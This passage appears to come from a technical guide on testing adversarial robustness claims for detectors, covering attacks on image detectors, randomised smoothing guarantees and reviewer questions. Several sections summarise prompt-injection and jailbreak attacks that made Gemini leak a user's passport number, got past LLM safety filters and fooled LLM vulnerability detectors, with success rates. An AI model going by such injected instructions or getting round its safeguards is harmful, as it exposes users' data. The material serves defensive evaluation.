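Here $z_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$, $h_t$ is the score from the detector for class $t$, and $\kappa$ is a small safety margin. If $t$ is "dog", for example, the attack first pushes the classifier to predict "dog" and then optimizes only against the dog detector. The attack was run for each of the nine wrong classes, with 100 PGD steps each, and the best result was kept.

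On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defence has no separate classifier and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. A similar change to the attack's objective lowered this version's robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

The developers' figures were too high, but the defence did provide some robustness, since an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier typically keeps close to 0% accuracy under such an attack. Tramèr and colleagues also gave reasons for thinking that 11% and 37% were close to the true values. The detectors were simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and doubling the attack's steps and adding ten random starts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. However, 37% was less than ordinary min-max training achieves, so the more elaborate design was not an improvement.

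### Re-attacking a fine-tuned Gemini

Much of the recent evidence comes from large language models. Many of them can read a user's email or calendar, so an attacker can hide instructions in a message that the model will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. Developers fine-tune models on successful attacks to resist it, much as they do with detectors, although these models are not strictly detectors.

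*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 against adaptive attacks. The team first tried 1,799 stored prompts containing attacks built against Gemini 2.0. Their success rate was 92% against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The team then ran three automated attacks on Gemini 2.5 itself. The table shows, for each attack, the share of test conversations in which its best injected text made the model send a user's passport number to the attacker.

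| Tool the attack exploits | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks. They report an average reduction in attack success rate of about 47%, which works out as 47 percentage points. But an attacker can choose the best of the three attacks, and for the calendar that attack's success rate fell by only 5.4 points. The fine-tuning data included the email tool but not the calendar, which may partly explain the smaller drop.

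The comparison is inexact for two reasons. The 18% is an average over many stored attacks, while the table shows the best text each attack found, so part of the gap comes from the difference in what they measure. Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than Gemini 2.0, which Shi and colleagues suspect made it easier to attack in some respects. They had no version of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial fine-tuning to compare it with.

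Google calls its attacks on Gemini 2.5 adaptive, a term that papers on language models often apply to any attack that uses feedback from the defended model. But Google used the same three algorithms to produce the training data and to test the fine-tuned model. The tests are therefore re-attacks, and an attacker who designed a new method for Gemini 2.5 might do better.

Shi and colleagues also tested eight added defences, including filters and warnings, on Gemini 2.0. They tried three attacks on each, which gave 24 comparisons. In 16 of these, attacks built against the defended model did at least as well as stored attacks. The stored attacks did better in the other eight, probably because the search got poor feedback from the defended model. These eight cases are another reason to count both kinds of attack.

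One of the added defences was a warning not to reveal private information. Combining it with Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. According to the paper, the warning probably suits this simple test better than real use, where a user may want the model to share such information.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues) got past all eight defences it tested,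 with success rates above 50%.

Three of the twelve defences relied on training with adversarial examples. The attack succeeded in every tested case against two of them, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The third, MetaSecAlign, is a fine-tuned version of the open model Llama-3.3, so the two can be compared directly. A fixed attack worked 35% of the time on Llama-3.3 and 5% on MetaSecAlign. A new search worked 100% of the time on Llama-3.3 and 96% on MetaSecAlign. Successful searches typically took 14 queries on Llama-3.3 and 37 on MetaSecAlign, so the fine-tuning did slow the attacker a little.

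Four others were filters, separate detectors that screen what the model reads or writes. Nasr and colleagues let their search see each filter's output and ran the search with several language models behind the filter. The last column shows how well the system still did its ordinary work when that model was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Filter | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | New search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | New search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
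|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

(The attack figures for Protect AI leave out some tasks that the filter made impossible by accident, so they aren't strictly comparable.)

PIGuard did best against the attacks, but the system did only about half as well on ordinary tasks with it. Tuning it to raise fewer false alarms might weaken its protection. With GPT-5 Mini, a quarter of the attacks failed when PromptGuard was used, but just as many failed in the row without a filter. A developer who didn't make that comparison could wrongly credit PromptGuard with stopping them.

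Min-max training did not guarantee robustness either. Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector fine-tuned in that way, had been reported to miss almost no injections, but Nasr and colleagues evaded it in every case.

### Detectors that answer repeated queries

An attacker who can query a detector can revise a failed example and try again. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, measured how much this helps against four language-model detectors of code vulnerabilities. Their attack changes only text that the compiler ignores. It uses the detector's explanation, tries ten versions, and revises them for up to five more rounds. For comparison, they also tried one fixed text that did not depend on the detector's answers.

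The success rates below count only vulnerabilities that the detector had caught before the attack. The last two columns are for a defence in which the detector analyses the code alone, in a separate step, before it sees the text that the attacker controls.

| Detector | One fixed text | First round | All rounds | First round, with defence | All rounds, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 10.5% | 81.7% | 97.4% | 18.3% | 49.6% |
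| VulnLLM-R | 6.3% | 62.8% | 91.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vul-RAG | 2.6% | 43.2% | 95.5% | 35.1% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial | 17.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 96.2% |

The full attack differs from the fixed text in more than repetition. In the first round alone, the attacker read the detector's explanation and tried ten versions. The later rounds raised the success rate further, especially for Vul-RAG, where it more than doubled.

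Later rounds mattered even more for OpenVul and VulTrial when the defence was in place. A test on OpenVul that stopped after the first round would have measured an attack success rate of 18.3%, but further rounds raised it to 49.6%. On VulnLLM-R, the defence held through every round. Simply telling the detectors to distrust the added text helped much less, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on three of the four by the final round.

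Another defence looks better than all of these. A separate language model removes claims that nobody can check against the code, and fewer than 3% of the attack texts got past it. This result is promising, but Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested the filter only on stored examples, the strongest texts they already had, and did not let the attack revise them against the filter. An adaptive attacker would write texts that the filter leaves in place and that still mislead the detector.

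### How much effort is enough

Developers can fairly object that adaptive testing has no end, because someone can always suggest one more attack and no number of failed attacks proves that the next will fail. Tramèr and colleagues add that for any given attack, a developer can build a defence that stops it without being robust, so no standard set of attacks can show that a defence is robust.

Nasr and colleagues describe the purpose of a test as trying as hard as possible to break the defence and failing. This doesn't require proving that no attack exists. The developer can then report how hard people tried, and readers can judge whether a real attacker would try harder. To report this, the developer has to settle four things.

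First, the attackers should include the developers and at least one independent party. Developers know their own defence best, and Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend time trying to break it by hand. But developers easily miss things in their own tests, as the thirteen defences of 2020 show. Several attackers are also better than one. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li used three language models to attack AI agents. Together, the three found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone.

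People and programs also find different weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and compared the participants with their own automated search on 29 tasks. At least one person succeeded on every task, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each task and the search ran only once. Among participants who attempted all 29 tasks, the best succeeded on 75%.

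The developer should also state how much computing time and how many queries the attackers had. Jain and colleagues recorded success rates of 0% to 1% on the attacker's first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of graphics cards can break it in a day. That standard is sensible for a system that protects private data. A school's essay detector mostly faces students with less time and money, so its developers could reasonably test against attackers with fewer resources, as long as they say so.

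Outside testers need access to the defence too. Tramèr and colleagues could re-test all thirteen defences because the developers had released their code or provided it on request. A company that doesn't want to release the parameters of $f_1$ can tell outside testers how the defence works, let them query the detector without the usual limits, and show them the scores it returns.

Finally, the developer should set a stopping rule before testing begins, because it is tempting to stop while the results look good. A natural time to stop is when more effort no longer helps the attack, as when Tramèr and colleagues gained only one more point from extra steps and restarts. But this may show only that one method has reached its limit. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and human attackers still succeeded on the tasks where it had failed.

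A company might give two outside teams three weeks each with the frozen detector and a fixed amount of computing time. The company would end the test early if the attack success rate passed the level at which it would reject the detector. If either team was still finding new kinds of successful attack in the last week, both would get another week.

Such a test is likely to become easier to run. Tramèr and colleagues held in 2020 that people must design adaptive attacks by hand. In early 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues found in *AutoAdvExBench* that AI agents could break 13% to 21% of a set of published defences on their own. The models behind those agents are now old. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attack, from July 2026, used an open model with 27 billion parameters to revise its examples, and that model is small by current standards.

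## Decide what robustness claim the tests support

A developer should claim no more robustness than the tests support. The table lists five claims, ordered from easiest to hardest to support. The numbers in the example sentences are invented.

| Claim | Model sentence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector recognises known adversarial examples | "$f_1$ misses 4% of 500 stored examples that attack $A$ built on $f_0$. We used none of them in training." | A higher miss rate on the same files |
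| It resists transfer from named detectors | "When PGD alters fakes within 8/255 using detectors $g$ and $h$, $f_1$ misses 6% of them." | New examples from $g$ and $h$ that $f_1$ misses clearly more often |
| It resists named attacks run on it within a stated budget | "PGD, with full access to $f_1$, 1,000 steps and ten random starts, gets 12% of fakes past it within 8/255." | A run of PGD with the same settings that gets clearly more fakes through |
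| It resists adaptive attackers of stated effort | "Two outside teams with full access and three weeks each got 20% of fakes past $f_1$ within 8/255." | An attacker with the same access, budget and effort who gets clearly more through |
| It has a proved guarantee within the budget | "For 60% of fakes, no change within the budget can make the detector pass them." | A permitted change that gets one of those fakes through, or an error in the proof |

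A narrow robustness claim can be true and still not help a buyer. Five outside attacks on the GREATER text detector succeeded about 6% of the time, and that figure remained correct for those five after another attack reached 46%. A proof of robustness to changes of 1/255 might also be less useful to a buyer than three weeks of failed attacks at 8/255, because the proof covers only smaller changes.

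Claims based on tests with fixed transformations need to be equally modest. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) tested a watermark detector on answers with up to five synonym swaps and on the output of one paraphrasing model. The paper says these tests "do not establish resistance to arbitrary rewriting or adaptive attacks".

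### Unshown robustness and refuted robustness

If nobody has rerun the attack on $f_1$, its robustness has not been shown. If a rerun succeeded, robustness under that threat model is either absent or limited to the measured rate.

Zimmermann and colleagues compare evaluating a defence to proving a theorem. A mistake in a proof doesn't show that the theorem is false, but nobody should rely on the theorem until someone repairs the proof. They argue that people should likewise presume a defence is not robust until its developers show otherwise. That is a sensible rule for a buyer, since stronger attacks have broken most published defences. But it is only a presumption, so a reviewer who finds only that the re-attack is missing can't report that the detector is broken.

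The deepfake study by Serrano and colleagues does not show that the retrained detectors are robust on images like those in the training data. It refutes their robustness on the second image collection, where old examples were enough to fool them.

A refutation also has limits. An attack that works within 8/255 refutes robustness at 16/255 too, because the larger budget permits all the same changes, but it doesn't show whether the detector is robust at 2/255. An attack that needs the detector's parameters doesn't show what an attacker with only queries could do. If a new attack succeeds less often than it did before the training, the training has helped. The developer can report the new rate and add that a better attacker may succeed more often.

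### How randomised smoothing proves a guarantee

Certified robustness means a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the detector's decision on a given input. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) describes randomised smoothing as a leading method because it works with large models and can certify fairly large changes.

Smoothing turns a detector $f$ into a new detector $g$. For each input, $g$ makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the majority answer. The robustness proof applies only to $g$, and $f$ may be as easy to fool as before.

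Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, uses a theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every number of the input, and $f$ flags a noisy copy with probability $p > 1/2$. Then $g$ goes on flagging the input after any change whose straight-line length is less than

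$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it.

The proof works because a change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. After a small move, the old and new clouds still largely overlap, so only a limited share of the votes can change. In the worst case, all of $f$'s mistakes lie on the side towards which the attacker moves. After a change of length $d$, the share of copies that $f$ flags is then

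$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $d < R$. How the attacker found the change makes no difference, so a cleverer search can't get around the proof.

In Li's experiments, $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the detector votes on 200 noisy copies of each network connection. Suppose $f$ calls all 200 malicious. That doesn't prove $p = 1$, because a slightly lower $p$ could produce the same result by luck. At 99.9% confidence, the lowest plausible value satisfies $p^{200} = 0.001$, which gives $p \approx 0.966$. Then

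$$R = 0.25 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.966) \approx 0.25 \times 1.826 \approx 0.456.$$

In one of Li's traffic collections, the attacker controls 14 features and may change each by up to 0.05 on a common scale. The longest such change has length $0.05\sqrt{14} \approx 0.187$, so the guarantee covers it. After that change, at least 86% of the votes would still be for "malicious". If $p$ had been only 0.6, the radius would have been 0.063, too small to cover that change.

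The radius grows slowly with the number of votes. With 10,000 unanimous votes instead of 200, it would be about 0.80. *RRISE* (2026) notes that the 2019 work used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, which comes to more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes each.

### Current guarantees for traffic and image detectors

Li built traffic detectors from two language models with 8 billion parameters each. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of connections that $g$ classifies correctly with a radius large enough for the 0.05 budget. Each figure is an average over normal traffic and several kinds of attack.

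| Traffic collection | Features the attacker controls | LLaMA3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 3.0% | 3.6% |

The proof of robustness comes from the vote, but fine-tuning raised certified accuracy. At a smaller radius of 0.05, models trained only on clean data had certified accuracies of 14% to 57% on the first two collections. Fine-tuning on noisy copies raised this to between 68% and 100%, because the models learned to give the same answer despite the noise. On the third collection, doubling the number of noisy copies raised certified accuracy to 76% and 69%. These two figures are probably also for the smaller radius.

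These guarantees cover small changes to features the attacker sets directly. A TCP flag, a marker in a packet's header, is either 0 or 1, so switching it changes that feature by 1. This is more than twice the radius of 0.456, so the proof at this noise level does not cover an attacker who switches even one flag. The proof also leaves out features such as overall flow rates, which an attacker can influence only through sustained behaviour.

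*Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies smoothing to systems that compare uploaded pictures with a list of known images. Its stated guarantee assumes that the listed image stays fixed and the attacker changes only the upload. Under those conditions, no change smaller than the certified radius can turn a match into a non-match.

### Why paraphrases and programs are harder

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so one idea is to use paraphrases as the noise. When Shill and Nandi scored five paraphrases of each document instead of the document itself, the AUROC of the detector Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on unattacked text and from 0.96 to 0.77 on attacked text, because the paraphraser overwrote the traces that the detector needed. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) describes a similar problem in images, where too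 much noise can hide the defect. Even if voting over paraphrases worked well, a proof of robustness would need a limit on how much the possible paraphrases of two texts differ, and nobody has a simple formula for that limit.

Huang and colleagues delete random words instead. Two texts that differ by a few edits can leave many of the same fragments after deletion, so they can prove robustness to any mix of a few insertions, deletions and substitutions. They report certified regions that contain up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than those of earlier methods. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 100-word text has about ten million one-edit neighbours, so that increase amounts to only about five more edits.

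Guarantees for text still cover only small edits. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certified a detector on a set of harmful requests. The average radius was 1.64 changed tokens (words or parts of words) with a million samples per prompt, and 1.39 with ten thousand. A paraphraser can exceed that by changing most of the words in an essay while keeping its meaning.

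*A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models* (2024) adds noise to the numbers that represent the words and to the word order. Its proof covers changes to those numbers up to a set limit. Huang and colleagues point out that guarantees of this general kind usually don't cover even one inserted or deleted word.

Malware can be changed in any way that preserves its function, so *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) argues that a guarantee for small changes doesn't address the relevant threat. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) has a further problem, which is that the theorem doesn't support the radius it calculates. It applies the formula for $R$ to 2,381 features of a program, but its noise erases a fifth of the feature groups and changes only a tenth of the remaining features, so any given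 feature stays exactly the same in about 72% of the copies. If $f$ reacts to a tiny change in that feature, most of the votes can flip at once.

Gimenez and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on how much the attacker changes the program. They chose 40 features that an attacker without the source code can increase but not easily reduce, such as the number of sections in a file, and used a monotonic detector, whose score never falls when a feature rises. If the attacker can only raise these features, every altered program scores at least as high as the original.

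They also ran eight attacks on 200 malware files that each detector had caught, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack.

| Features | Detector | AUROC without attack | Files that resisted all eight attacks | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen features | Monotonic decision trees | 76.2% | 100% | Yes |
| 40 chosen features | Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | No |
| 40 chosen features | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | No |
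| Thousands of standard features | Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% | No |

The first two detectors have the same measured robustness, but they support different claims. The attacks on the neural network succeeded on none of the 200 files, but their true success rate could still be about 1.5%, and a longer attack might do better. The detector with the proof is safe from every attack that only raises the features, but it is much worse at recognising malware. The proof's protection also depends on the attacker not having the source code, because someone who has it can remove features.

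### Three replies from defenders

When a white-box attack succeeds, defenders often respond that real attackers rarely have the detector's parameters. That is a legitimate threat model, but claiming robustness under it requires a separate black-box re-attack on $f_1$.

Developers can't assume that keeping a detector secret will protect it. Eddoubi and colleagues tested two commercial detectors on 50 generated images before and after an attack that had no access to either detector. Sightengine caught 66% of the images before the attack and none afterwards, while HIVE caught 60% before and 44% afterwards. The sample is small, but secrecy clearly protected Sightengine far less than HIVE.

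Everyday file handling, such as JPEG compression, can partly weaken an attack. In the same study, the attack lowered the AUROC of three CLIP-based detectors by 86.5% to 97.6% in relative terms without compression, and by 45.2% to 67.2% with it. But the attack was not designed to survive compression, and a real attacker could design one that was.

Another reply is that the company can retrain its detector after each attack. This needs evidence about time. Suppose the company takes $D$ days to notice a new attack and release an update, and attackers then take $A$ days to find another one that works. The detector is open to attack for a share of the time equal to

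$$\frac{D}{A + D}.$$

That share is 91% if $D$ is ten days and $A$ is one, and 9% if the values are swapped. Noticing the attack may take the longest, because a fake that passes the detector raises no alarm.

Attacking detectors can also take less computing time than retraining them. Eddoubi and colleagues needed up to 18 hours on four graphics cards to retrain a single detector, but eight hours on one card to attack all seven. They retrained the detectors on a new image collection, so a short fine-tuning run could be faster.

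Retraining is more useful where the company can recheck old material. A platform can run $f_1$ on last month's uploads and remove the fakes that $f_0$ missed, and a test on stored examples is the right evidence for that use. Rechecking helps a bank much less if it has already paid out on a forged document.

Making evasion slower is also worthwhile, even if evasion remains possible. A report should give the computing time per success, which is the average time per attempt divided by the success rate. In the ten-round experiment by Zhou and colleagues, this rose from about 9 seconds to nearly six minutes by the eighth round. Six minutes per text might stop someone who needs a million texts, but it probably wouldn't stop a student who needs one.

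A claim about how much effort an attack takes has to be based on the easiest attack that works. Making a gradient attack forty times slower achieves little if ordinary rewriting still evades the detector. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers, without any search, lowered the balanced accuracy of fine-tuned detectors by 12 to 13 points. Some attacks also take less effort per text as they are reused, because an attacker can train a paraphraser once and run it on thousands of texts.

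### Rewriting an overclaim

Serrano and colleagues write in their conclusion that adversarial training (AT) "substantially reduces ASR in white-box and gray-box scenarios", where ASR is the attack success rate. They add that the benefit shrinks on other data. For their PGD-trained detectors in the "white-box" case, the evidence supports this sentence:

> "Training on PGD examples reduced the average success rate of three attacks on FaceForensics++ images from 85.7% to 20.2% with perturbations of up to 9/255, but we built all the attacks using ordinary detectors of the same designs, not the retrained ones."

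### Questions for reviewers and buyers

If a developer can't answer the second or third question, robustness against an attacker who searches the current detector is unshown.

1. What may the attacker change, what can the attacker see, and how many attempts are allowed?
2. Which version of which detector did each attack consult?
3. What share of fakes got past the exact version on offer under at least one new attack, and what was the share for the original detector?
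4. How many genuine inputs does that version flag at the same threshold?
5. What shows that the attacks that failed were strong enough?
6. Who outside the company tried to break the detector, and with how much time, computing and access?
7. If there is a proved guarantee, which changes does it cover, and for what share of inputs?
8. If the developer relies on secrecy, retraining or cost, where are the black-box re-attack, the update times or the cost per success?
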